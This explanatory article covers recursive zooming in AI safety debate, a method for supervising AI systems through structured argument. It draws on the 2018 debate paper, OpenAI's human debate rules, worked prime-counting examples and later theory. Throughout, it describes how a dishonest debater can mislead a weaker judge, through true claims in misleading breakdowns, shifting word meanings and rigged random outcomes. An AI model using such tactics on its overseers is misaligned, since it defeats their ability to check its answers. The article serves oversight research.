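# Recursive zooming in AI safety debate: settling an argument on one disputed step

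## What is recursive zooming in an AI safety debate?

AI safety debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check unaided. Two AI systems defend rival answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge picks one winner. Developers can then train the systems by rewarding each for winning. Supporters hope that, under good rules, telling the truth wins more often than lying.

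Recursive zooming lets a judge decide such a debate without reading the full argument. For a hard question, that argument may have thousands of steps, more than any judge could read. The debaters pick one part of the argument on which they disagree and hold a new round about that part alone. They repeat this until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

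Recursive zooming has been part of debate as an AI safety technique from the start. The technique goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from the AI company OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), described debaters moving to "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) still introduces debate this way, as a contest in which each side can "recursively zoom in" on flaws in the other's arguments.

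### Why judge a contest at all

People can teach a machine some tasks by demonstrating them, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. For other tasks, people cannot give a demonstration but can recognize a good performance. Few people could control a robot's joints to make it do a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, where a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even when it is fully explained, because any flaw is too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but its criticism may be wrong, in which case somebody has to point out the flaw in the criticism, and so on. In a debate, two systems carry on this exchange until the judge has enough information to decide.

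OpenAI compared debate to a courtroom, where expert witnesses argue before a jury that knows far less than they do. The 2018 paper relied more on the board game Go. Suppose AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, recommends a move. A novice cannot tell whether the move is good, but can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that reply, and let the two play to the end. Anyone who can count the score then knows which side won.

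The comparison with Go makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is. The rules of Go determine the winner once the game is over, and players can't change the result by arguing, whereas no such rules settle an argument in English. Irving and colleagues instead relied on one hypothesis, that debaters will find it "harder to lie than to refute a lie." The usefulness of the whole method depends on this hypothesis, which they treated as an empirical matter to be settled separately for each setting. OpenAI also conceded that people might turn out to be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, because they lack the ability or believe what they want to believe.

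### The debate game of 2018

In the original game, both agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and names a winner, following an instruction such as to prefer the agent who said the most useful true thing. Each agent tries to maximize its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so any gain for one is a loss for the other.

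During training, the agents play against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did. Once they play well, a user can take the opening answer without running the rest of the debate, because an agent trained against a capable opponent should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

Irving and colleagues use the running example of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who had to decide at this point would side with Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

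The stopping rule matters because a debate that ended whenever the judge felt sure would reward whoever spoke at the right moment. The judge felt able to decide after the second statement and again after the third, but each time the next statement overturned that impression.

The exchange also leaves out most of what bears on the question. Nobody mentions that Bali has nicer beaches, or that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her original proposal of Alaska. This rule would be odd among people trying to learn from each other. Irving and colleagues defended it by saying that they were describing trained agents, which already use the best argument available to them. An agent that changes its argument halfway admits that its opening was not its best.

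### Claims, trees and paths

Bob claims that the traveler should choose Bali. He might support this with two smaller claims, or subclaims: that Bali will be warm, and that the traveler can get there in time. He also relies on an inference step, the claim that these subclaims together establish the larger one. The inference step can fail even if both subclaims are true, for instance if the traveler dislikes heat. Each subclaim may need its own support. Bob could support the second by pointing out that expedited service takes two weeks and the flight leaves in a month.

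The argument tree is the whole argument written out in full, with each claim above the subclaims that support it. A branch is one subclaim together with everything beneath it. A path is the line of branches that a single debate follows from the top of the tree to the bottom, and the leaf claim is the claim at the end of the path, on which the judge rules. In the passport example, the leaf might be that expedited service takes two weeks, which the judge can look up. A claim is a leaf only because the debate stops there, and a debater could instead split this one into claims about processing times and mailing times.

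Irving and colleagues pointed out that a debate can be short because it follows only one branch of the argument tree, whereas ordinary written arguments are long mostly because they go down every branch. Even an argument that looks like one long chain, such as a simulation that computes each state of a physical system from the previous one, can be structured as a tree. One debater states the result at the halfway point as well as at the end, the other says which half contains the error, and the debate continues with that half alone.

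An answer's correctness still depends on the entire tree, including the parts nobody discussed. The 2018 paper proposed that a single path is evidence about the rest if strong opponents choose it. Suppose Bob wants to defeat Alice's argument and can attack it anywhere. If he knows of a flawed branch, he should attack it. If he picks the most promising line of attack he can find and it leads to a leaf claim that holds up, the judge learns that he did not expect to do better on the branches he passed over. The paper compared this to an amateur watching two professionals play one game of Go. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves, but the winner is probably the better player. Similarly, the winner of a debate is probably right, but not certainly.

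This reasoning depends on Bob being a capable opponent. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described one debater as having a tree in its head and the other as moving down through it to look for a flawed leaf. She added that a win is informative to the judge only if the losing side played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. If a weak opponent fails to find an error, that is no evidence that the argument is free of errors. This is one reason the proposal uses two copies of the same model. It is also one reason Barnes regarded debate as a source of training signal over many games and saw little reason to trust the result of a single game between untrained players.

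Barnes also distinguished the argument tree from the game tree, which contains every response either debater could make at each point, including evasions and mistakes. The figure in the 2018 paper shows a tree of all possible debates, so it is a game tree. Recursive zooming moves through the argument tree, one level per round.

### From good play to written rules

The five steps in "AI safety via debate" (2018) don't require debaters to narrow their dispute. The paper describes narrowing as an expected result of good play, and it did occur in one informal test. OpenAI built a website on which two people argue about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may say anything, true or false, and may reveal one pixel, which the judge can trust. Alice might say honestly that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is lying,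 can't concede that it is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The dispute narrows to one pixel that Bob can't plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it and wins. Staff who tried the game found that the honest player tended to win, though they published no score, and they usually slowed down the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance.

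Arguments about physics have no natural bottom level like the pixels of a picture, and in free-form debates dishonest debaters often evaded the point at issue. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI therefore wrote rules that made debaters narrow the argument. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) presents these rules and remains the most explicit set of instructions for a zooming debate that people can hold. People stood in for the AI systems. The debaters understood a physics puzzle thoroughly, unlike the judges, and one debater honestly defended the right answer while the other defended a clearly worse one. In one puzzle, the question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

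### One round, step by step

Each round starts with a claim, an objection to it, and a depth limit, which is the number of further rounds allowed. One debater defends the claim, and the other defends the objection. The round then runs as follows.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four supporting claims, and the whole of it, including the claim or objection at the top, must fit into 250 characters, or roughly forty words.
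2. Each debater reads the other's argument and writes objections, again at the same time as the opponent. There may be any number of them, but together they must fit into a separate allowance of 250 characters. A debater can object to a particular subclaim or to the overall structure of the argument, which is to say its inference step.
3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument of the debater who conceded it. To challenge an objection is to stake the debate on its being wrong.
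4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round, with one player defending the original claim and the other defending the objection. The depth limit falls by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the debate, though the new round may lead to another in its turn.
5. If no challenged objection is left, or the depth limit has reached zero, the judge decides.

When several objections have been challenged, the rules do not specify which one to pursue. The team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the format under unfavorable conditions.

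Both debaters must build their own argument as well as attack their opponent's. The team required this because they had noticed that a dishonest debater could break a problem down in a misleading way and then make only true claims within that breakdown. An honest debater who only criticized seemed to do worse against this tactic than one who also made a constructive case. The debaters write at the same time, so neither gains an advantage from going first or last.

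Letting debaters concede points keeps side issues from using up rounds. A debater who has made a careless but harmless slip can accept the correction and move on. Concessions also help the judge. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one of the two debaters is perfectly honest, so any claim both debaters agree on counts as true. They acknowledged that nothing guarantees this assumption, but argued that it doesn't need to hold in every debate, because honesty is the best strategy if a judge who reasons this way prefers it to every dishonest strategy more than half the time.

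The judge receives the text of every round in one document but rules only on the last round, using the earlier ones as context. The judge decides whether the final claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it. A debater gets no credit for having looked stronger in the first round. The instructions also cover what the judge should infer when a debate ends early because the debaters conceded every objection. The team was "pretty sure" that it had this part wrong, because a debater who is already losing has reason to raise almost any objection, which makes the concessions hard to interpret.

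### Nine primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the format with a question easy enough for a reader to see the error at every stage. They asked how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater says nine.

The rules require supporting claims, so the dishonest debater splits the range at 10 and says that there are five primes up to 10, which leaves four above 10. The count above 10 is correct. The dishonest debater could have put the extra prime in the upper half instead, but at least one of the two counts had to be wrong for the total to be nine. The honest debater objects that there are only four primes up to 10. Conceding this would bring the total to eight, so the dishonest debater challenges the objection, which becomes the topic of the second round.

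The dishonest debater must now defend the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). Splitting the range at 5 gives one subclaim that there are three primes up to 5, which is true, and another that there are two "between 5 and 10," which is ambiguous. If the second range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, and the subclaim is true. But 5 is then counted twice, so the subclaims no longer support a total of five. The honest debater resolves the ambiguity by cross-examination, which means questioning a saved copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate continued. The copy answers that the range is above 5 and up to 10. This makes the subclaim false, and the honest debater objects that the range contains only one prime. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the inference from the subclaims to the total instead.

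In the third round, the dishonest debater has to defend the claim that there are two primes above 5 and up to 10. The debaters contest no further objections, so the judge rules. Of the five numbers to check (6, 7, 8, 9 and 10), only 7 is prime. The objection stands, the honest debater wins the round, and the judge accepts eight rather than nine as the answer to the original question.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection | Primes actually in the range |
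|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 2, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 2 primes above 5 and up to 10 | There is only 1 | 7 |

The judge never looked at a number above 10 or confirmed that the total is eight. The ruling shows only that the argument for nine contains a false claim. Eight wins because it was the other side's answer, and because the opponent could have attacked it but chose to let the debate be decided by the count below 10.

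The example is a smaller version of one that Irving and colleagues described in 2018. In theirs, Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number and up to half of it. Bob points to the half in which her count is wrong, she divides that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Only Alice gives counts in that version, and Bob only points. Under the OpenAI rules, both sides argue in every round, and the debate can stop wherever the judge can decide, which here was at a range of five numbers.

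### Other designs, and debates without zooming

The 2019–20 rules are one design among several. Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a variant in which each debater can propose where to go next and one proposal is chosen at random. The debaters also argue over which of two answers to a question is better, because Barnes and Christiano had found it too hard to define when a loosely worded claim is "true."

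Theoretical proposals depart further from ordinary argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyzes problems that split repeatedly into the same number of subproblems, until the last level consists of individual steps to check. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. Bob can either object that her conclusion is too fragile, meaning that errors in a few subclaims would overturn it, or select one subclaim for the next round, but he doesn't build a case of his own. After a set number of rounds, the judge rules on whichever subclaim they have reached. Bob may select subclaims by a weighted random draw, so he doesn't need to know where the error is, whereas a debater who objects to a particular subclaim under the OpenAI rules is in effect claiming to know where it is.

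Many debate experiments have no recursion. In the image test of Irving and colleagues, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words. The debates covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, and the judges read everything before choosing an answer. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares three short formats, in which A speaks alone, B replies to A, or A also answers B's reply. A's answer to B helped when the researchers had weakened the judge, but it showed no advantage in preliminary runs with the ordinary judge.

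*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates in which one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and two rounds of speeches followed. The judge received the full transcript. When the researchers removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening positions, the judges did about as well as before. This result leaves open whether a round confined to one disputed step would help, because the rebuttals ranged over the whole solution and the judge had to weigh them all together instead of basing the verdict on a single step.

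## Why must a false claim contain a false part?

Settling a debate on one disputed step makes sense only if a wrong answer always rests on at least one wrong step. This is true under certain conditions. Suppose a debater supports a conclusion with several subclaims and an inference step. If the subclaims and the inference step are all true, the conclusion is true. So if the conclusion is false, at least one subclaim or the inference step must be false.

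The principle guarantees only that at least one part is false, so a dishonest debater can surround one false subclaim with ninety-nine true ones. A false part refutes the argument but does not necessarily refute the conclusion, since people sometimes argue badly for true conclusions. Even a debater with the right answer therefore needs an argument free of errors.

Li and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require every subclaim to be true. The debaters agree in advance on an aggregation rule, which must give the right answer to the larger question whenever the answers to the smaller ones are right. Alice answers each smaller question yes or no, and she loses at once if her answers don't combine to give the larger answer she is defending. If her larger answer were wrong but all her smaller answers were right, the rule would give the right larger answer instead of hers, and she would fail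 this check. So if she passes with a wrong larger answer, at least one of her smaller answers must be wrong.

### Following the false part down

Suppose Alice's claim is false and Bob opposes it. Her argument contains a false part, which Bob picks as the topic of the next round. Alice must now support that part, and her new argument contains a false part for the same reason. By induction, Bob can reach a false claim at every level, including the leaf claim that the judge rules on.

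An honest claimant is safe by the same reasoning. If Alice's conclusion is true and she uses only true subclaims and sound inference steps at every level, then Bob has no false part to choose, and every path he takes ends in a true leaf claim.

Some arguments offer alternatives, any one of which would be enough. A claim of the form "A or B" is false only if both A and B are false, so whichever one the claimant chooses to defend is false. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) combines the two cases in a debate about the output of a logic circuit. The debaters work backwards from the output and take turns choosing which input to follow. The honest debater can always choose an input that has the value they need, and the path ends at a value the judge can look up.

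### Counting primes by halving

The prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues illustrates the induction. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, 95 of them at most 500 and 73 larger. Suppose Alice claims 170. She must also say how many there are up to 500, and subtraction gives her count for the upper half. If she says 95, she is committed to 75 in the upper half, two too many. If she says 97, her count for the upper half is right but her count for the lower half is wrong. In the run below she says 96, which makes both counts wrong by one, and Bob names the upper half. They continue to split whichever range he names.

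| Halvings so far | Range in dispute | Alice's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 170 | 168 |
| 1 | 501 to 1,000 | 74 | 73 |
| 2 | 751 to 1,000 | 37 | 36 |
| 3 | 876 to 1,000 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 876 to 938 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 876 to 907 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 892 to 907 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 892 to 899 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 896 to 899 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 898 to 899 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 899 | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, Alice is claiming that 899 is prime. The judge finds that it is 29 × 31, and Alice loses. At each split she could choose which half to put the extra prime in, but one half had to include it. 899 was a fairly good choice because it has no small factors. The judge only added and subtracted counts and tested one number. If Alice had claimed 168 and given correct counts at every split, Bob would have had no winning reply.

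Each doubling of the range adds only one halving, so a debate about the primes up to 2ⁿ takes about n halvings. The debaters must do much more work, because Bob must know the correct count for every range that Alice splits. Irving and colleagues noted that the best known method for an exact count up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps.

### Long computations and PSPACE

The same construction works for a long computation if each step fully determines the next. Suppose Alice claims that a program reaches a certain final state after 1,024 steps. In each round, she states what the program's memory contains at the midpoint, and Bob names the half with the error. After ten rounds, a single step remains, which the judge can carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies this to computations that consult human judgment along the way, and the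 judge still checks only one step.

This construction explains the best-known theoretical result about debate, which concerns a class of problems called PSPACE. A yes-or-no problem belongs to PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size n, such as n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. The computation may take exponentially long, but halving 2ⁿ steps down to one takes only n rounds, and the debaters can write down each midpoint because the memory is small. A judge with polynomial time can therefore settle the dispute.

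Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. They prove it by a shorter route. A judge working alone can solve problems in P, and a judge who checks one proposed answer can solve those in NP. If Bob may reply to the proposal, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply. Each further turn adds another "there is a statement" or "for every reply," and textbooks show that any PSPACE problem can be written in this form with polynomially many turns. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one such problem.

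The theorem concerns ideal players with unlimited computing power. Irving and his co-authors called it an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which Irving also co-wrote, describes the assumption of unlimited power as too strong.

### Four assumptions behind the proof

Words have to keep their meanings from round to round. If a debater can keep changing what a phrase like "between 5 and 10" means, each part of the argument is true on some reading, and the opponent has no fixed false claim to point to.

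The proof shows only that a false part exists. Bob also has to find it, and if he can't, he may lose to a false claim. Li and colleagues point out that the 2018 result depends on Bob identifying the flawed subclaim himself, which could take far more computation than Alice needed to write the subclaims down.

The judge has to be right about every leaf claim that a debater could reach, because a dishonest Bob chooses the path as freely as an honest one. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 997 is not prime. Bob can keep naming whichever half contains 997 until only 997 is left, and Alice loses even though her count of 168 is correct. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work with a judge who gives wrong answers to some limited set of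 questions.

Finally, the conclusion must break down into parts that a person can check. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah stated this assumption precisely in the discussion under Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). Every question with a correct answer must have an argument tree in which a person can verify each leaf, and can verify each larger answer by assuming the smaller ones are correct. The person must also never approve a wrong answer based on correct smaller ones. Shah called this Weak Factored Cognition. It is "weak" because the debaters have to find the tree and the person only has to check it.

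Demski answered with a question about what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish, then "fish" is the true answer, but nobody can produce an argument for it, however long. Shah agreed, and said the answer to hope for is that the question can't be settled on the available information. So the principle protects a true answer only if a debater can support it.

### Random steps

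Suppose Alice has to simulate 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and reports 1,000 heads. The chance of this is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but Bob gains nothing by repeatedly halving the sequence. He ends up disputing a single toss, and heads is a plausible result for any single toss. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their simulation protocol fails for this reason whenever the steps involve chance. A dishonest debater can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks reasonable but the final result is extremely improbable.

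They considered several repairs. One is to fix the random numbers in advance as part of the question, so that only one outcome is correct. The theorem then holds, but they thought real systems probably couldn't learn to play the resulting game, especially if small differences early in the simulation have large effects later. Another is for Bob to point to an implausible overall statistic, such as the share of heads, but they doubted that one always exists. Bob could also present a second, equally plausible run that supports a different answer. However, a dishonest debater could do the same to discredit a fair sample.

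Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a better repair in 2023. At each step Alice states the probability of an outcome. She then gets a number between 0 and 1 from an isolated copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from an isolated copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the outcome occurs if the result is no larger than the stated probability. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater controls the outcome. Bob can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then estimates the true probability from repeated samples and compares it with the one Alice stated.

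In one example, Alice leaves a study out of a review of research on caffeine and learning, and estimates a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. So if her estimate is wrong, Bob again has something false to catch.

With this repair, tiny errors in the stated probabilities can add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume a limit K on how much these errors can shift the final result. If every step's probability is off by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result is off by at most K times that amount. The number of samples the judge needs grows with K², so for a computation of T steps, the method saves much effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

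### Evidence that adds up

A claim can be false even when all the evidence given for it is true. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain because the pressure is falling, the cloud is thick and the wind is coming off the sea. All three observations are correct and make rain a reasonable prediction, but the day stays dry. Bob could object that the observations don't prove that it will rain, but that objection would defeat almost every honest argument from evidence.

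Irving and colleagues suggested requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain can be right even if the day stays dry. If Alice has misled the judge, the false part is a confidence level that she set too high. The researchers added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so this approach would need testing.

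*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has the claimant, rather than the opponent, find the error. The opponent assigns a probability to each of the claimant's subclaims, and the claimant has to pick one probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

Stated confidences still have to combine into a conclusion. Irving and colleagues proposed that one debater summarize the evidence and the other challenge any aspect of the summary. They expected this to work perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, and were unsure about other cases. Even an average takes many rounds to check. For a million measurements, the debaters have to compare means over smaller and smaller subsets, which takes about twenty halvings, and describe each subset in a way the judge can understand.

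An explicit rule for combining evidence makes it easier to show that a false claim has false parts. Suppose Alice says that a drug counts as effective if most studies found it effective, and that 60 of 90 did. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 45 studies found the drug effective, so she has misdescribed at least 15 of the 60.

### Demski's objections

Demski wrote *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* to look for a case for debate that does not depend on breaking questions into trees. The essay and the discussion below it dispute three assumptions of the PSPACE argument.

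One assumption is that the judge has limited time but is otherwise perfect. Demski imagined a person choosing between delivery routes who approves any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. With a judge like this, the winning opening statement may simply be the most persuasive one, and later rounds are spent correcting the judge's mistakes instead of helping the judge evaluate harder questions. Demski therefore expected debate to handle a class of problems closer to NP than to PSPACE.

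Demski proposed assuming instead that every bad argument has a convincing explanation of what is wrong with it. Shah replied that this isn't enough, because if good arguments also have convincing but dishonest rebuttals, the players can't tell honest from dishonest play by what wins. Demski largely accepted this, but hoped that dishonest rebuttals would be harder to find during training.

Demski also objected to the judge accepting unexamined claims, such as Alice's count for the lower half in the prime example, on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. Demski had already raised the problem of judging in *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), and did not want judges to pretend that debaters are honest at a stage of training when they often aren't. One of the people behind the OpenAI debate rules replied that debate needs this trust, because if many of the unexamined claims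 were false, most large trees would contain an error and most debates would return bad answers. That seems right, but the judge's trust is still justified only after the training that depends on it has worked.

The third objection is that an argument tree may never reach a leaf. One player says that 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks this into simpler sums. The other says that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the second player can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on indefinitely. Every round contains a false subclaim, as the principle requires, but the debate never reaches one that the judge can check directly.

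Shah's proof that honesty wins avoids this by making the opponent attack the honest player's tree, which is finite. Demski accepted the proof on that condition but pointed out that the OpenAI rules allow the debate to follow either player's argument. Shah suggested pursuing both, which would take twice the work. The commenter involved in the OpenAI rules instead relied on the depth limit, arguing that an answer whose tree reaches checkable leaves within the limit will beat one whose tree doesn't. The commenter acknowledged that this does not help when a debater knows something but has no argument for it that people can follow and that fits within the limit.

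## What if every premise is true but the reasoning is bad?

In the principle that a false conclusion must have a false part, the parts include the inference step. If the debate rules let Bob dispute only the subclaims, Alice can defend a false conclusion using only true subclaims, and Bob has no winning reply.

Suppose a tenant asks which of two apartments costs less to live in. Alice, who is lying, says the one on Oak Street. Her two subclaims are that the rent there is $900 a month, compared with $1,000 on Elm Street, and that both landlords charge the same for parking. Both are true. But the rent on Elm Street includes heating and the rent on Oak Street doesn't. Heating costs $150 a month, so Oak Street comes to $1,050. If Bob has to pick one of Alice's subclaims for the next round, the debate moves to the leases. The judge reads that the rent on Oak Street is $900 and rules for Alice.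 The tenant gets the wrong answer even though the debate narrowed to a checkable fact and the judge ruled correctly on it.

### Disputing a premise and disputing an inference

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) separates these two disputes using an argument from Euclid. Premise A is that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other. Premise B is that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal to each other. One reader might doubt A or B but grant that Z would follow if they were true, while another might accept A and B but doubt that Z follows. Achilles agrees that neither reader is yet logically required to accept Z.

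In a debate, the premises are the subclaims. The judge settles a dispute about a premise by finding out whether it is true, and a dispute about an inference by taking the premises as given and deciding what they support.

The research organization Ought (2020) asked people to make this second kind of judgment in an experiment on film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, either true or false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge saw only one step. Some judges had to judge how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true.

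When Ought accepted a claim only if about three quarters of the ratings for every step were above 50%, 9 of the 25 false claims passed. Ought then examined these errors and found that in eight of the nine, judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. There was no subclaim that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

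The second expert had no way to point this out, because rebuttals had to consist of quotations from the review, and no quotation could show that the argument left out a piece of evidence. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations. The error counts varied a great deal depending on how Ought combined the ratings, but the restriction to quotations would have hindered the second expert however the errors were counted.

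### True statements in a misleading breakdown

In OpenAI's physics debates, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often made only true claims within a misleading breakdown. The honest debater had to pick one of the claims for the next round, but none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano later called this problem "misleading implications."

The team's puzzle about an ice cube with an air bubble can illustrate this. The water level stays the same when the cube melts, because a floating cube pushes aside its own weight of water and the meltwater weighs practically the same as the cube. A dishonest debater who says the level falls could argue that part of the bubble takes up room below the waterline and that this air escapes when the ice melts. Both statements are true, but a judge thinking about the lost air may forget that the ice above the surface also melts and makes up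 the difference.

The honest debater can present the argument about weight as a rival case. That doesn't help if the next round has to be about one of the dishonest debater's statements, because the honest debater would then have to deny something true.

### Objecting to the structure

This is why the OpenAI rules of 2019 allow objections to an argument's structure. In the ice-cube debate, the honest debater could object that the argument leaves out the ice above the surface. If the dishonest debater challenges this objection, the honest debater supports it in the next round with new claims, such as that some of the ice floats above the surface and adds water when it melts. The debaters are arguing about facts again, and the judge can check them. If the dishonest debater concedes the objection instead, the dishonest argument no longer shows that the level falls.

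Barnes and Christiano handled the problem differently in their later rules, which have debaters answer subquestions instead of stating subclaims. Each argument includes one additional question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" A debater can therefore choose the inference step for the next round. In the apartment debate, Bob would accept Alice's figures for rent and parking and choose this question. He would answer "Elm Street" and support his answer with the cost of heating.

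This kind of comparison suits informal arguments better than asking whether the subclaims imply the conclusion. Even an honest list of housing costs doesn't strictly imply which apartment is cheaper, because the list could omit something. A judge who insisted on strict implication would reject almost every honest argument. The added question only requires the judge to decide which answer has better support.

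This is still hard to judge. Barnes told Filan that the judge sees the main question with both debaters' answers, along with a few subquestions and their answers. Ought's judges had a similarly small amount to read, and they often failed to notice missing evidence. A debate gives the judge more help, because the opponent can say plainly what is missing. This is harder when the other debater shifts the meaning of a term between the premise and the inference.

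### Agreeing on the inference in advance

The aggregation rule of Li and colleagues takes the inference step out of the dispute altogether, because everyone accepts the rule before the debate starts. Formally, it is a simple procedure M. It takes the original question x, the smaller questions y₁ to y_q that Alice breaks it into, and her answers z₁ to z_q. M first accepts or rejects the breakdown, without considering her answers. If it accepts, it computes an answer to x from z₁ to z_q. With L standing for the correct answer to a question, the condition that the rule must meet is:

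If M accepts the breakdown and zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i, then M(x, y, z) = L(x).

Alice loses at once if M rejects her breakdown or if her answers don't combine to give the answer she is defending.

In the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues, arithmetic plays this role. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 20, because there are four up to 10 and three from 12 to 20. Both counts are correct, but neither range includes 11, which is also prime. Under the OpenAI rules, Bob would have to notice the gap and object to the structure. If the rules instead require the ranges to cover the whole interval without overlapping, Alice's breakdown is invalid and she loses without Bob having to object.

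For informal questions, somebody first has to find a rule that meets the condition. "The apartment with the lower rent costs less" doesn't meet it, because Alice can answer every question about rent correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A longer rule that adds up rent, heating, electricity and parking also fails to meet it if one of the buildings charges for garbage collection.

Li and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts a social science claim as true if a majority of the published papers in the area support it. If journals tend to reject studies that find no effect, most published papers may support a false claim. Under the OpenAI rules, Bob could raise this as an objection to the structure, but he can't once he has agreed to the majority rule. The choice of rule also affects his chance of catching a lie by sampling subclaims.

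An aggregation rule can also penalize honest debaters. Li and colleagues want people to be able to verify easily that the rule meets its condition, so they allow it to reject some correct breakdowns that are hard to verify. They consider the rule useful if it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. A debater with a sound but unusual argument then has to restate it in an accepted form or lose. This is a small burden in arithmetic, where a few forms of argument cover most questions, but it would be much larger in a debate about whether a policy is wise.

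### Breaking down a disputed inference

If Bob says only that Alice's conclusion doesn't follow, the judge has nothing to check, so Bob has to say what is wrong with the inference. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed schema for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, includes a test for whether a reason hides "a contradiction, missing premise, weak warrant, or unsupported source." A warrant is the assumption that connects a reason to the conclusion. Once Bob names a specific fault, he can make claims to support his objection, and the debate can narrow further.

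A debater can attack a warrant with a counterexample. Bob could find two other apartments where the one with the lower rent costs more overall, and the judge could confirm this from the bills. This would refute the assumption that lower rent guarantees lower costs, but if Alice says only that lower rent usually means lower costs, one exception proves little. The debaters therefore need to know how strong a connection Alice is asserting. *TRACE* similarly requires a system to identify the kind of claim and the standard of support it needs before a debate can be useful.

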